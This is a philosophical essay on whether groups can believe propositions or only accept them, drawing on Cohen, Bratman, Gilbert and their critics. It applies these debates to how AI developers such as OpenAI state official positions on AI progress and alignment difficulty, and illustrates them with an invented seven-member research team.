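# Can a research team believe something, or only accept it? Group belief and the official positions of AI developers

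## Belief, acceptance and what it means for a group to hold a view

Group belief is a topic in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and opinion among people who depend on one another. People commonly say that a jury believes a witness, that a board believes a merger will serve the shareholders, or that a research team believes its result will hold up. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes such sentences true. Some think the sentences describe what the members think. Others think a group can have a belief of its own. Still others think groups never believe anything and only adopt positions that suit their purposes.

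AI developers often talk this way. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how far it has automated its own research, OpenAI wrote that if the work is responsible, "we believe automated AI research will yield models that directly enhance human welfare". The post carried OpenAI's byline and no author's name, as Fortune (2026) noted, so there is no obvious person to ask. It might be true that OpenAI believes this because most of its staff do, or because its leaders do. It might also be true because the company has settled on saying so and acting accordingly, whatever anyone there thinks in private.

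### Belief and acceptance

Much of the dispute goes back to a distinction that the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) between belief, which is passive, and acceptance, which is active. To believe a proposition p is to be disposed, when the matter comes up, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". To accept p is to adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. Gilbert and Pilchman's *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* gives both definitions. A person who accepts p uses it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in a particular context, and can do this whether or not p feels true to him.

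*The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* (Lynch 2022) retells Cohen's example of a lawyer who thinks his client is guilty. The lawyer formed that opinion involuntarily, in response to the evidence. His profession still obliges him to accept that the client is innocent, and he reasons from that premise when he prepares the defense. If the client was elsewhere, the witness must have seen somebody else, so the lawyer has reason to ask how dark the street was. A person can also believe something without accepting it. A juror who learned something damaging about the defendant outside the courtroom still believes it, but she has to keep it out of her reasoning about the verdict.

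The philosopher Raimo Tuomela argued that Cohen's feelings of truth amount to little more than the thought that the proposition is true. Leslie Stevenson objected that a person may feel that a spouse is in the house while knowing that the spouse is dead, and that feeling hardly looks like a belief. Later writers have mostly dropped the feelings and kept the rest of Cohen's account. On their view, to believe something is to take it to be true.

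The word "taking" still needs some care. Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper with butter on his list picks up margarine and crosses "butter" off. He may have mistaken the margarine for butter, or he may have knowingly let it count as butter because the store had none. He believes he has bought butter only in the first case, but a bystander would have seen the same thing in both.

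Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another where it is also relevant. This is the point that matters most for organizations. Bratman starts from planning, where people with limited time settle some matters in advance and then reason from them, using premises that are not limited to what they believe. He distinguished such acceptance from mere supposition and from pretense.

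His main case is a construction project. The planner must decide whether to build everything at once or in two stages, and each subcontractor can give only a range of likely costs. Suppose there are three subcontractors and each estimates between $40,000 and $60,000. The planner takes the top of every range for granted, arrives at $180,000, and asks whether she has that much. If someone then offers her a bet on the final bill, won by the closest guess, she will reason differently and name a figure nearer the middle. Her beliefs about the cost are the same in both cases. As Lynch explains, an underestimate could leave her bankrupt with half a building, while an overestimate would do her far less harm, and this difference matters only for the budget.

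A person can also believe something but, out of caution, not accept it. In another of Bratman's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that a ladder is stable but doesn't accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on whether she is right.

### The six contrasts

Rejectionists, Gilbert's name for philosophers who hold that groups accept views but never believe them, use a longer list of differences between belief and acceptance. Gilbert and Pilchman give six, following a survey by Kay Mathiesen. Most of the illustrations below come from cases Lynch collects.

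| | Belief | Acceptance | What the contrast means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Involuntary | Voluntary | The lawyer could have turned down the case, and the premise of innocence with it, but he could not choose what the evidence led him to think. |
| Aim | Truth | Utility | A false belief has failed as a belief, whereas an accepted premise does its job if it serves the purpose at hand. |
| Influence | Evidence shapes it | Practical goals shape it | Galileo publicly accepted that the Sun goes round the Earth because the Inquisition threatened him, and no observation came into it. |
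| Integration | Ought to fit with one's other views | Need not fit | A judge who acquits a man of fraud for lack of proof may still refuse to invest money with him. |
| Context | Holds across contexts | Holds in some contexts only | The top-of-the-range figure governs the planner's budget and has no place in her bet. |
| Degree | Comes in degrees | All or nothing | A judge can be fairly confident of guilt, but her verdict is guilty or not guilty. |

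Aim and influence are distinct, though they are easy to confuse and Lynch treats them as one item. Suppose a father thinks his son is innocent because he cannot bear the alternative. Hope has shaped his belief, but it is still a belief, and if the son is guilty, the father is wrong.

Some rows of the table are less secure than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) describes a continuing dispute over whether people can control their beliefs. Voluntarists hold that people can sometimes believe at will, for instance when the evidence is ambiguous. The evidence for technology forecasts is often ambiguous. The row on degree is also open to question, because Lennertz argues in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that one can accept a proposition about probabilities. A planner may therefore adopt "there is a one in ten chance of delay" as a premise,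 and a percentage in a public statement does not by itself show that anyone believes it. Lynch also concedes that acceptance may be a family of attitudes, since Galileo's outward show of assent has little in common with an assumption made for a budget. It therefore seems best to treat the six contrasts as fallible signs of belief or acceptance. They also come from the study of individuals, and the two sides disagree about whether they apply to groups.

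### Whose view is the group's view?

Anthony Quinton gave the deflationary answer in the 1970s, writing that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphorical, indirect way of describing its members' beliefs. He called such descriptions summative. On the simple summative account, a group believes that p if and only if all or most of its members believe that p. This account is attractive because it requires no group mind.

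"Most" is a rough measure. *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, by the summativist Broncano-Berrocal, gives the example of the Brexit vote, which was 52 to 48 percent. Some people would say this showed that the British believed they should leave the European Union, and others would want a larger majority. The bigger difficulty is that members do not count equally. Tuomela therefore separated a group's operative members, who have the authority or the responsibility to act for the group, from the rest. What the operative members agree on determines the group's view. In a company they might be the board or the heads of research, depending on the question. A payroll accountant is very unlikely to be an operative member on the question of how AI systems behave.

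A summativist can accept this and count only operative members, and can also weight their opinions. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group of ten in which an expert's opinion earns five points and anyone else's earns one. Two experts think that p, for a total of ten points, and the other eight members think that not-p, for a total of eight. Under the group's rules, its opinion is p, though eight of the ten people who decide think that not-p.

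Summative accounts, however refined, hold that a group believes something only if at least one member believes it. Non-summative accounts drop this condition. The argument for dropping it relies on cases, such as Shokri's example of ten friends who want to go camping. Suppose each of them privately thinks that Banff is the best place, but none knows that the others agree. If asked where they are going, any of them would say that they have not decided, so matching opinions do not seem to be enough for group belief. In a second version, each friend has a different favorite that the others cannot stand, and after some discussion they settle on Banff, which none of them thinks is the best place. If asked why they chose it, they may well reply that they believe it is the best option. This is a divergence case, in which few or none of the members personally hold the group's view, as can also happen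 with a committee report.

Both halves of the argument are open to challenge. Shokri thinks that the compromise over Banff shows a group deciding what to do, and that non-summative accounts mistake such decisions for beliefs. Broncano-Berrocal doubts that intuitions about cases can settle the matter, and he offers a case that prompts the opposite intuition. Every member of a board finds the chief executive obnoxious but wrongly assumes that the other members like the executive. A shareholder who polls them in confidence reports that the board thinks the chief executive is obnoxious. That report sounds right, even though the directors know as little about one another's opinions as the silent campers did.

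Tuomela's own account is non-summative. A group believes that p when its operative members, acting in their positions and under the group's system of authority, jointly accept that p and mutually believe that they have done so. The other members tend to go along with this, or at least ought to, and the group mutually believes this as well. No member has to think that p is true. Margaret Gilbert, whose work set off much of the present debate, instead requires the members to jointly commit themselves to believe that p as a body. Rejectionists generally grant that what Gilbert describes exists but deny that it is belief. "Group view" can serve as a neutral term for whatever the members jointly stand behind, whether or not it is belief.

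### Official positions and working assumptions

An official position is a claim that an organization publishes in its own name. OpenAI's post on research acceleration contains many. An essay on the same website signed by the company's chief scientist is a different sort of document, because a person answers for it. A working assumption is a proposition that someone adopts for planning without claiming it is true, like the $180,000 in the construction budget.

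The most relevant official positions here concern the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. Fortune defines alignment as ensuring that AI models follow human intentions and adhere to human values. Alignment difficulty is how hard this will be to achieve, especially in systems more capable than today's. According to the chief scientist's essay, it is difficult partly because future systems must keep to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

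Companies use the language of belief and the language of acceptance side by side. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company is "not certain everything we believe is correct", which is how people talk about beliefs, since beliefs come in degrees and can be wrong. But a footnote to *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, says that "we treat the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic", and the same sentence goes on to say what the company believes about studying safety empirically. Treating a risk as catastrophic is a policy, much as people who handle guns treat every gun as loaded even though they know that many are not. The post on research acceleration similarly says that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", which resembles the case of the ladder. OpenAI is declining to rely on a premise,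 which does not commit it to predicting that alignment will fall behind.

A reader who confuses a belief with a working assumption will ask for the wrong evidence. If OpenAI believes that automated research will yield models that enhance human welfare, it is fair to ask what supports the prediction, how confident the company is and what would change its mind. If the prediction fails, the company was mistaken. If this is a working assumption, the relevant questions are what happens if it is wrong in either direction, what other premise was available, and whether the company's plans follow from it. A cautious budget was not a mistake just because the plumber charged less than his estimate, and a planner who budgets for the bottom of every range may be reckless without holding any false beliefs.

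Published criticism of OpenAI already divides along these lines. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, criticizes the policy OpenAI draws from its professed uncertainty without disputing the uncertainty itself. MIRI argues that, given a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, nobody should build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz instead rejects several key assumptions of OpenAI's document, but grants that it is a strong document if one starts from them.

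Cohen had already asked whether hearers should presume that a statement expresses what its author believes or what its author accepts. The question is harder for a company, because a company may be capable only of acceptance. If the rejectionists are right, OpenAI's "we believe" expresses only a premise from which the company plans and speaks, and readers should ask early on what purposes the premise serves. If Gilbert is right, the company can actually believe what it says, and can be mistaken in that belief, even where its employees privately think something else.

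## How a joint commitment produces a group view

Gilbert builds her account on decisions, starting with those a person makes alone. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then scolds herself because she had meant to go to the cafe. Even if Sophia chose the place on a whim, she makes a mistake if she acts against her decision before changing her mind. Gilbert calls this a personal commitment. It need not involve morality, and Sophia can drop it as easily as she made it.

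Several people can also commit themselves together. Suppose Bob says to Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she answers, "Yes! Let's." Each has openly expressed readiness to commit the two of them to dancing together. Each also knows that the other has done so, knows that the other knows it, and so on, which philosophers call common knowledge. Gilbert requires nothing more for a joint commitment, so Bob and Lily became jointly committed when Lily answered, and Bob could not have created half of that commitment beforehand.

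These conditions are easy to meet. Silence is often enough to express readiness, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, and joining under coercion still counts as joining. In *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life*, Żełaniec (2015) reports that Gilbert thinks people must understand what a joint commitment is to enter one, but need not have heard the phrase.

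Unless the parties have a special understanding, only all of them together can cancel a joint commitment. For example, Joe works for a construction company whose members have jointly committed to build a house. If he announces that he has had enough and walks off the site, he breaks the commitment, but it still binds him and everyone else. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) still lists this need for the others' agreement among the main facts that an account of joint action has to explain.

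Each party also owes it to the others to act as the commitment requires, so the others have what Gilbert calls the standing to demand that he do so and to rebuke him if he doesn't. She distinguishes having this standing from being justified in using it. If Anna and Marco have committed themselves to waiting together for Roberta, Anna has the standing to tell Marco not to walk away, even if scolding him would be unkind or unwise. A robber who demands money at gunpoint has no such standing. The obligation comes from the joint commitment itself, whatever its content, so a person can be obligated to do something and still be right, all things considered, not to do it.

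Seumas Miller, reviewing Gilbert's 2014 book *Joint Commitment*, doubts that expressions of readiness can bind anyone. A person who tells another that he is ready to commit himself has, Miller argues, only reported his state of mind, and two such reports do not obviously create an obligation. Miller also asks what sort of obligation this is, since Gilbert says it is not moral, yet it is plainly more than Sophia's duty to stick to her lunch plans. Lily's "Yes! Let's" partly answers the first doubt, because in context it settles the matter and does not merely report her state of mind. The second is harder to answer, because Gilbert's best evidence for the obligation is that people rebuke colleagues who break ranks, which does not show what kind of obligation it is.

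### The two formulas

Gilbert has stated her account of group belief in two main ways.

- **Joint acceptance (1987 and 1989):** a group believes that p if and only if its members jointly accept that p. They do so when they have openly expressed their willingness to let p stand as the group's view, and this is common knowledge among them.
- **Joint commitment (the later formula):** a group believes that p if and only if its members have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body.

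The first comes from Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) and her book *On Social Facts* (1989), which she wrote before the article but published after it. In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), she used the second to answer the rejectionists.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the 1989 book already contained the idea of joint commitment, and Gilbert gave it more weight over the following years. The later formula avoids the word "accept", which became confusing once philosophers began to use it in Cohen's sense, for a policy of relying on a premise. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that someone who hears that Jack will lose the election and replies "I accept that" may just mean that he believes it. The later formula also makes the obligations easier to explain, because they follow from the joint commitment that now defines a group belief, as they do in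 Gilbert's accounts of agreements and social conventions.

Two other misunderstandings led her to choose her words more carefully. Some readers of her 1989 book thought that each member makes a conditional commitment, such as "I will if you will". Gilbert says she never meant this. Bob expresses his readiness, understanding that no commitment will exist unless Lily does the same. She had also called people who share a joint commitment a "plural subject", which some readers took to mean a new center of consciousness. Gilbert and Pilchman avoid the phrase.

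It is less clear how much of ordinary talk about group belief the account should cover. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1994 Gilbert regarded her conditions as sufficient for group belief and as its core, and allowed that people might extend the notion to other cases. Yet the later formula uses "if and only if", which makes the conditions necessary as well. It seems fairest to judge the account by cases in which people have settled on a view together.

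### Speaking "as a body"

Members of a group who believe a proposition p as a body undertake to emulate a single believer of p through what each of them says and does, which requires no group mind. An observer who took them all to be mouthpieces of one person should conclude that this person believes p. Żełaniec quotes Gilbert's example of John and Doris, who jointly commit to believe that Doris, who is ill, will recover. Neither has to think so personally, and either would find it hard to bring about such a belief on purpose. But when they are together, neither may flatly say that she will not recover.

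The members' other obligations to one another depend on the proposition. People who collectively believe that smoking is bad have reason not to smoke, while a collective belief in the big bang has little effect on their daily lives. When the members work together, they are obligated to one another to assume that the proposition is true.

Members do not have to pretend to agree with the group's view. A member can say "Personally, I doubt whether p" without breaking the commitment, because "personally" makes it clear that she is speaking for herself. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, follows Gilbert in calling such an opening a "preamble". Without one, she would be voicing the doubt as a mouthpiece of the group, which would spoil the impression that the members form a single believer. Whether she needs a preamble depends on the setting. Gilbert describes a seminar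 whose members have jointly committed to believe that the notion of group rights is viable. In the seminar they owe one another support for that view, but if a friend asks one of them about it elsewhere, she can presumably say what she thinks without a preamble.

Deborah Tollefsen, another philosopher of collective belief, objected that the account is circular, since the members cannot do their part unless they already understand what it is for a group to believe something as a body. The idea of emulation helps answer this objection, because the members need to know only how one person who believes p would talk and act, which they have learned from knowing such people all their lives. Żełaniec raises a more troublesome objection, that a single believer first and foremost believes, while the members together can copy only the believer's behavior. Townsend also worries that people can commit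 themselves to having a belief because it would be useful, without asking whether it is true. Rejectionists emphasize this point, and also that members seem able to adopt a group view at will.

### When one person settles the view

In the cases so far, everyone expresses readiness for the particular commitment. People can also give someone else the power to commit them. Suppose Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go," and he says, "Okay!" When Tom picks a place, he commits them both. Similarly, the members of a group can jointly commit to believe as a body whatever their leader expresses belief in on certain occasions. If the leader then says on such an occasion that eating meat is wrong, all the members, even those who were absent and don't know what the leader said, are jointly committed to believe this as a body.

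Large organizations seem to need something of this kind. Tuomela complained that Gilbert's account suits reading clubs and small committees but not a company like IBM, where nobody on the assembly line has expressed readiness to believe with everyone else that profits are down. Gilbert has suggested that the account applies directly to the board of directors, and that a convention makes the board's beliefs count as the company's. The directors would then be the operative members, and workers could have no part in forming the company's belief and learn of it from the newspaper.

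It is less clear what such a worker owes anyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Gilbert, parties to a joint commitment know their obligations, since otherwise nobody could hold them responsible for breaking them. But if a leader can settle the group's view while members are absent, some of them will not know what they owe. An employee who contradicts a company position she has never heard of probably deserves a correction, and a rebuke only if she does it again. Gilbert and Pilchman set these cases aside, although they grant that such cases may be common.

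### The case against summative accounts

Gilbert argues that shared opinions are not enough for a group view, and then that a group can have a view without them. The silent campers who all privately preferred Banff illustrate the first claim. Gilbert thinks that a group may still lack a belief even if most of its members hold it and all of them know this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with a company that appoints the same people to two committees, one to write a dress code and the other to assess the new phones. All of them think that spandex pants are unsuitable for the office, and all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable, but the phone committee need not have any view about it. Since the committees have the same members with the same opinions, those opinions cannot explain the difference. Gilbert explains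 it by what the members have committed themselves to in each capacity. Most philosophers who work on group belief agree with her about such cases, though Angelo Corlett has defended a simple summative account.

Gilbert's second claim rests on cases in which a group's view can diverge from its members' own views. Joe, wanting to be pleasant, says to Karen, "Lovely day!" and Karen, wanting to be agreeable, says, "Yes, indeed!" They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" This sounds right whatever Joe and Karen privately think of the weather. In a more extreme case, Mark forcefully asserts that a defensive war is justifiable, though he thinks the opposite. Roz, who thinks that no country may ever take up arms against another, says "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. Gilbert holds that either of them can now properly say, "We believe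 that a defensive war is justifiable."

Philosophers often use the example of a hiring committee. Suppose each of its five members has a different favorite, but all of them rank the same candidate second. To avoid a stalemate, they settle on her and report that the committee believes she is the best candidate. No member thinks so, so a summativist would deny that the committee believes it. On Gilbert's account the committee can believe it, because each member was ready to let that stand as the committee's view and all of them knew this.

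As with the compromise over Banff, one can reply that the committee only decided what to do, in this case whom to hire. How its members behave afterwards would help to show whether that is right. Suppose one of them tells the dean that another candidate was better than the woman they chose. If his colleagues protest that they had all agreed she was the best, they take him to owe them support for the judgment itself. If they object only when he tries to block her appointment, they share just the decision to hire her.

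A group's view can differ from its members' views without any tact or bargaining. In Pruss (2019), *Nonsummativism about group belief*, an employer hires three consultants to find out whether an applicant, Alice, is smart and honest. They agree that one member will investigate whether she is smart and another whether she is honest. The leader then writes "Alice is" on a sheet of paper and passes it to one investigator, who adds her finding and the word "and". The other investigator then adds the second finding. The team can therefore reach a conclusion that no member has drawn. Gilbert can treat this as a case in which the members agreed in advance to stand behind whatever the procedure produced. For anyone who wants group beliefs to respond to evidence, it is a better example than Roz and Mark, because both investigators were trying to find out the truth.

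The cases vary in how strongly they support Gilbert's view. Żełaniec notes that Gilbert sometimes starts from a group with one dissenter, such as a poetry club in which a single member dislikes a poem but nods along, and that Gilbert then concludes that a group may believe something none of its members believes. A summativist who requires only that most members hold the belief can accept the case of one dissenter. Gilbert's stronger conclusion depends on cases like Roz and Mark, where it is also most tempting to say that two people are being polite and neither they nor the group believes anything.

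### Seven researchers

An invented example shows how the conditions work in a research team. Seven researchers at an AI company must state whether current alignment methods will carry over to the next generation of models. Each has a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, that they will. Ada and Ben are at 0.8, Chloe is at 0.55, Dev and Elif are at 0.5, and Farid and Grace are at 0.3. In this example, a person believes something when her credence is at least 0.75, so only Ada and Ben believe that the methods will carry over. Farid and Grace think the methods probably won't, and the average credence is about 0.54.

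At the end of a long meeting, Ada proposes that the team answer yes. Ben agrees. Chloe says she can live with it. Dev wants to go home and says "fine", and Elif goes along because Ada is senior to her. Farid says yes because he thinks a no would cost the team its budget. Ada asks whether everyone agrees and looks around the table. Grace, who has had every chance to object, nods.

The team can now meet all of Gilbert's conditions. Each researcher has openly expressed readiness to let the answer stand as the team's view, and everyone saw the others do so. They don't need to know each other's credences, and their motives don't matter. If Grace had refused, the seven would have had no joint commitment, unless they had agreed beforehand to stand behind the majority. In that case, she would have been committed even if she had voted against the answer.

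If they meant only to write "yes" on a form and forget about it, they have jointly committed to saying something, which falls short of believing it as a body. Gilbert's account applies if they also undertook to speak as a team that believes the methods will carry over, and to plan their joint work accordingly. The table shows what each may say in this second case when the team presents its answer or plans its work.

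| Member | Credence | May say | May not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | "We think they will carry over, and so do I." | "The team has changed its mind," when only she has. |
| Ben | 0.8 | "They will carry over." | "That was only Ada's opinion." |
| Chloe | 0.55 | "Our answer is yes. Personally, I'd put it just above even." | "It's barely better than even." |
| Dev | 0.5 | "The team expects them to work. I can't tell, myself." | "Nobody can tell." |
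| Elif | 0.5 | "We expect them to work." | "We haven't taken a view." |
| Farid | 0.3 | "We said yes, though I personally doubt it." | "We should plan on their failing." |
| Grace | 0.3 | "The team's view is yes. Speaking for myself, I think they'll fail." | "They will fail." |

Elif may speak for the team without revealing that she is undecided, because the preamble is optional and meant for members who want to voice their own opinion. Gilbert also expects the parties to state the view with an appropriate degree of confidence, so Farid would break the commitment if he read out the answer with a smirk. How confident he has to sound is unclear, since the researchers agreed on a plain yes and never discussed a probability. They could instead have jointly committed to the statement that the methods have about a 54 percent chance of carrying over. That would have been a different group view,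 and Farid and Grace would have had much less reason to distance themselves from it.

If Grace tells the head of research, without preamble, that the methods will fail, Ada has the standing to object that this is not what they agreed. Ada may still be wrong to object. If Grace has seen a test result that management urgently needs to know about, she ought to report it whatever she owes her colleagues. As far as this commitment goes, Grace can presumably say what she likes about the methods over dinner with a friend from another company.

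The team can also reconsider its view. Gilbert describes an alliance of three states that believes bombing a certain country will achieve the alliance's goal. One delegate asks whether it will, another says that this isn't clear, the third agrees, and the alliance has a new view. Ada could start such a discussion if new results lowered her credence to 0.2. Until the others joined her in giving up the old answer, the team's view would still be yes, and Ben would be the only member who believed it.

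## The case that groups only accept, and the replies

Rejectionists agree with most of what Gilbert would say about the seven researchers. They grant that the team made a commitment together, that the commitment outlasts any one member's change of mind, and that people would naturally report it by saying the team believes the methods will carry over. They object only to the word "believes". Aguisoul, who thinks group belief is really majority belief, notes that most of the recent objections to non-summative accounts are rejectionist.

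Gilbert and Pilchman point out that rejectionism claims both that group views are not beliefs and that they are acceptances. Each claim needs its own argument, because a group view might be neither.

### Cohen on organizations

Cohen applied his distinction to organizations himself. Once we get behind the metaphors, he wrote, we find that they "are typically engaged in accepting premises or pursuing goals". His argument against organizational belief runs as follows:

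1. To believe that p is to be disposed to feel it true that p.
2. An organization has no feelings, so it cannot be disposed to have them.
3. Therefore, an organization cannot believe that p.

Cohen added that organizations, like adult human beings, can put into words what they accept or decide. They therefore meet the requirements for acceptance but not for belief. He took sentences such as "the nation believes that p" as a figurative way of saying that most of the nation's members, or most of its official representatives, believe that p. On this view, "OpenAI believes that p" may be a loose but true report about the company's executives, while the company itself only accepts that p.

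Gilbert and Pilchman agree that groups have no feelings, if a feeling is a subjective experience, but they object to defining belief by a feeling that something is true. Tuomela and Stevenson had already given reasons to doubt that definition. Cohen also based his account on individual people. All the examples he introduces it with are about them, and he discusses groups only later and briefly. Even if he is right about individuals, he may have described only the form that belief takes in them.

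Cohen's version of the argument won't persuade anyone who rejects his definition of belief, and most later rejectionists don't appeal to feelings. But there is a harder problem that doesn't depend on feelings, which is how a company could take something to be true, if that is what believing it means.

### Views as means to an end

K. Brad Wray argued in 2001 that what Gilbert describes "is a species of acceptance". He kept credal feelings in his account of belief, but his main argument does not need them:

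1. A group adopts its views as means to realizing its goals.
2. Nobody adopts a belief, properly so called, as a means to a goal.
3. Therefore, group views are not beliefs, and they are better understood as acceptances.

Wray also argued that if group views were beliefs, groups would seem prone to change their minds for irrelevant reasons, and would often look irrational. Suppose the seven researchers answered yes because the team would have lost its budget if they had said no. The company then guarantees the budget, and a week later the team changes its answer to no, although nobody has run another test. A person who changed her beliefs about alignment methods because of good news about money would be irrational. But the team's behavior makes sense if its answer was only a premise it needed for a while. Wray's interpretation is more charitable here, which counts in its favor.

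In reply, Gilbert distinguishes the members' motives from the group's reasons. According to Townsend, Gilbert regards the motives as causes of the group's view. Farid's worry about the budget helped produce the team's answer, but the budget was not necessarily the team's reason for it. Likewise, even if every member is merely going along with a proposition, the group may not be.

Gilbert meant her example of an alliance of three states to show this. Each delegate wants the bombing to stop for his own country's reasons, but none mentions those reasons in the meeting. Instead, one argues that bombing may well work against the alliance's goal, given the people they are fighting. Gilbert concludes that the alliance gave up its old view because of what the enemy was like, which is a reason to think the old view false.

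Even if the delegates would have welcomed any argument for stopping, the alliance may still have a belief, because people also form beliefs from arguments they want to hear. A father who cannot bear to think his son guilty may seize on a weak alibi and come to believe that his son is innocent.

The reply is much less convincing when members state a practical reason openly. If Ada had told the meeting that they should say yes to protect the budget, and the others had agreed for that reason, the budget would have been the team's reason and not just Farid's private motive. Wray seems right about group views of this kind. He has not shown that all group views are like this, and we can often tell whether one is from what the members said to one another when they adopted it.

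### Whether groups can believe at will

Wray and the philosopher Anthonie Meijers also objected that groups can adopt their views at will. Raul Hakli developed this objection in most detail in 2006. It is the most widely discussed of the rejectionist arguments covered here, and it goes like this:

1. Nobody can acquire a belief directly, simply by deciding to have it.
2. A group can acquire a group view directly, simply by deciding to have it.
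3. Therefore, group views are not beliefs.

The word "directly" matters because people can influence their beliefs indirectly. De Ridder (2022) explains in *Group belief reconceived* that a person can make himself believe that a door is open by opening it. He can also choose which questions to look into and how much evidence to gather. But once he has looked, what he believes depends on how things seem to him. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a husband who wants to believe that his wife does not flirt with other men, and who turns away whenever a man approaches her. He is controlling his evidence, which everyone in the debate agrees people can do.

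De Ridder sharpens the contrast by arguing that joint commitments look more like actions than like beliefs. A person who acts can often choose both an aim and how to achieve it. A believer can at most choose which propositions to consider. She cannot choose the aim of believing, so she cannot believe something because it would make her happy. A group that makes a joint commitment can choose both the proposition and its purpose in committing to it, whether that is finding the truth or protecting its reputation.

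Not everyone thinks belief is involuntary, but de Ridder points out that the difficulty remains without this assumption. Even if people have some control over what they believe, groups still seem to have much more control over their views.

Hakli calls involuntary attitudes of this kind "proper beliefs" and voluntary ones "acceptances". With these labels, both rejectionist claims follow if group views are voluntary, so the claim that groups accept things depends largely on Hakli's choice of words. Pretending is also voluntary, and Bratman distinguished it from acceptance. To show that a group view is an acceptance in Cohen's sense, a rejectionist must also show that the group uses it as a premise.

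Gilbert answers that rejectionists look at the wills of the members when they should look at the will of the group. Roz decided to agree with Mark, but her decision was not a decision by the two of them. Gilbert and Pilchman develop this answer with three cases.

**The train carriage.** Six strangers are sitting in a train compartment. One says, "Phew! It's far too stuffy in here," and the others murmur that it is. They now have a group view about the air. But on Gilbert's account they were not a group until they formed that view, so no group existed beforehand that could have willed it. Gilbert and Pilchman hold that only the agent who accepts a proposition can will that acceptance into being, unless someone has special authority to do so on the agent's behalf. They conclude that the passengers' view is not an acceptance.

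The case is ingenious, but its conclusion is doubtful. Suppose several people start a chess club by signing a charter that bars anyone under eighteen. The club did not exist before they signed, but the age limit is the club's own policy from its first day. If a group can start with a policy, it can presumably also start with an acceptance, which Cohen defined as a policy. A rejectionist could also deny that six people who agree about the air have become a group.

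The members of a philosophy department have been meeting for hours when one professor says, "This meeting has gone on long enough," and the rest murmur their assent. The department already existed and could have willed this view, but Gilbert and Pilchman think it did not. They think the members' wills do not add up to a will of the group, even when expressed publicly, because the group has to establish a will as its own, however informally.

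Gilbert and Pilchman contrast this with an earlier exchange in the same meeting. The professors were discussing low morale, and one who had studied athletic teams said that they needed to believe their department was one of the best in the world. The others agreed. Gilbert and Pilchman say that this exchange did express the will of the group. The professors resolved to have a certain view, whereas later, when they were tired, they simply came to have one.

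A person can accept something without first resolving to accept it. Bratman's planner can take $180,000 as her figure without first deciding to adopt a premise, and her acceptance is no less voluntary for that. So the fact that nobody in the tired department resolved to form a view does not show that its view was involuntary. De Ridder also has a less demanding idea of a group's will, on which a group wills something when it uses a decision procedure that its members endorse. Many group views would be voluntary in this sense even though no resolution came before them.

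Gilbert and Pilchman then ask whether a group can ever will its view into being. Fran says to her partner Trudy, "We need to believe that our future is bright," and Trudy agrees. This gives them a shared goal, but they do not hold the view until they make a second joint commitment. They do so when Trudy, after a pause, says, "Our future is indeed bright!" and Fran concurs. Gilbert argued that they had not willed the view into being directly, since the first agreement did not produce it. She also admitted that having such a goal may be off-color.

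Hakli granted that the couple must make a new joint commitment, but replied that "nothing special is required for that." Gilbert and Pilchman answered that something might still go wrong between the two steps. Somebody might interrupt the conversation, Fran might have second thoughts, or both might lose interest.

De Ridder thinks this misses the worry. The process may have two steps, but the couple can still freely choose what to believe. He seems to be right. Someone who decides to mail a letter still has to walk to the mailbox and may be interrupted on the way, but mailing the letter is fully voluntary. If Fran were trying to convince only herself that the future is bright, she could say so aloud as often as she liked and remain unconvinced, because the future would also have to look bright to her. As a couple, she and Trudy can complete the process just by talking.

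Gilbert and Pilchman allow, however, that when the couple move from goal to view without difficulty, the connection may be too direct for the view to count as a belief. They say that this, together with the first two cases, would mean that group views are neither acceptances nor beliefs. The argument from voluntariness therefore succeeds against Gilbert's formula as it stands, but only as a reason to deny that group views are beliefs in the ordinary sense. De Ridder concedes this and amends the formula so that group views count as beliefs only if they are reached by a procedure that members think reliable.

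### Concepts made for individuals

Gilbert and Pilchman think the debate starts from a mistake about method. Philosophers developed their concepts of belief and acceptance by thinking about individual people, and rejectionists then assume that a group view must be one or the other. Gilbert and Pilchman recommend studying collective belief as its own kind of thing, much as Plato studies justice in the *Republic*. He expects his inquiry into justice in a city to help with his inquiry into justice in a person, but conducts each largely on its own terms. It should not be surprising if group views fit neither concept. Philosophers can then ask what people's beliefs and groups' beliefs have in common, and Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that both may aim at truth.

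They cite Deborah Tollefsen's *Rejecting Rejectionism* (2003) for similar remarks. Tollefsen called the rejectionists' opponents "believers", a label Broncano-Berrocal also uses. Gilbert and Pilchman avoid it, presumably because they don't insist that group views are beliefs in the rejectionists' sense.

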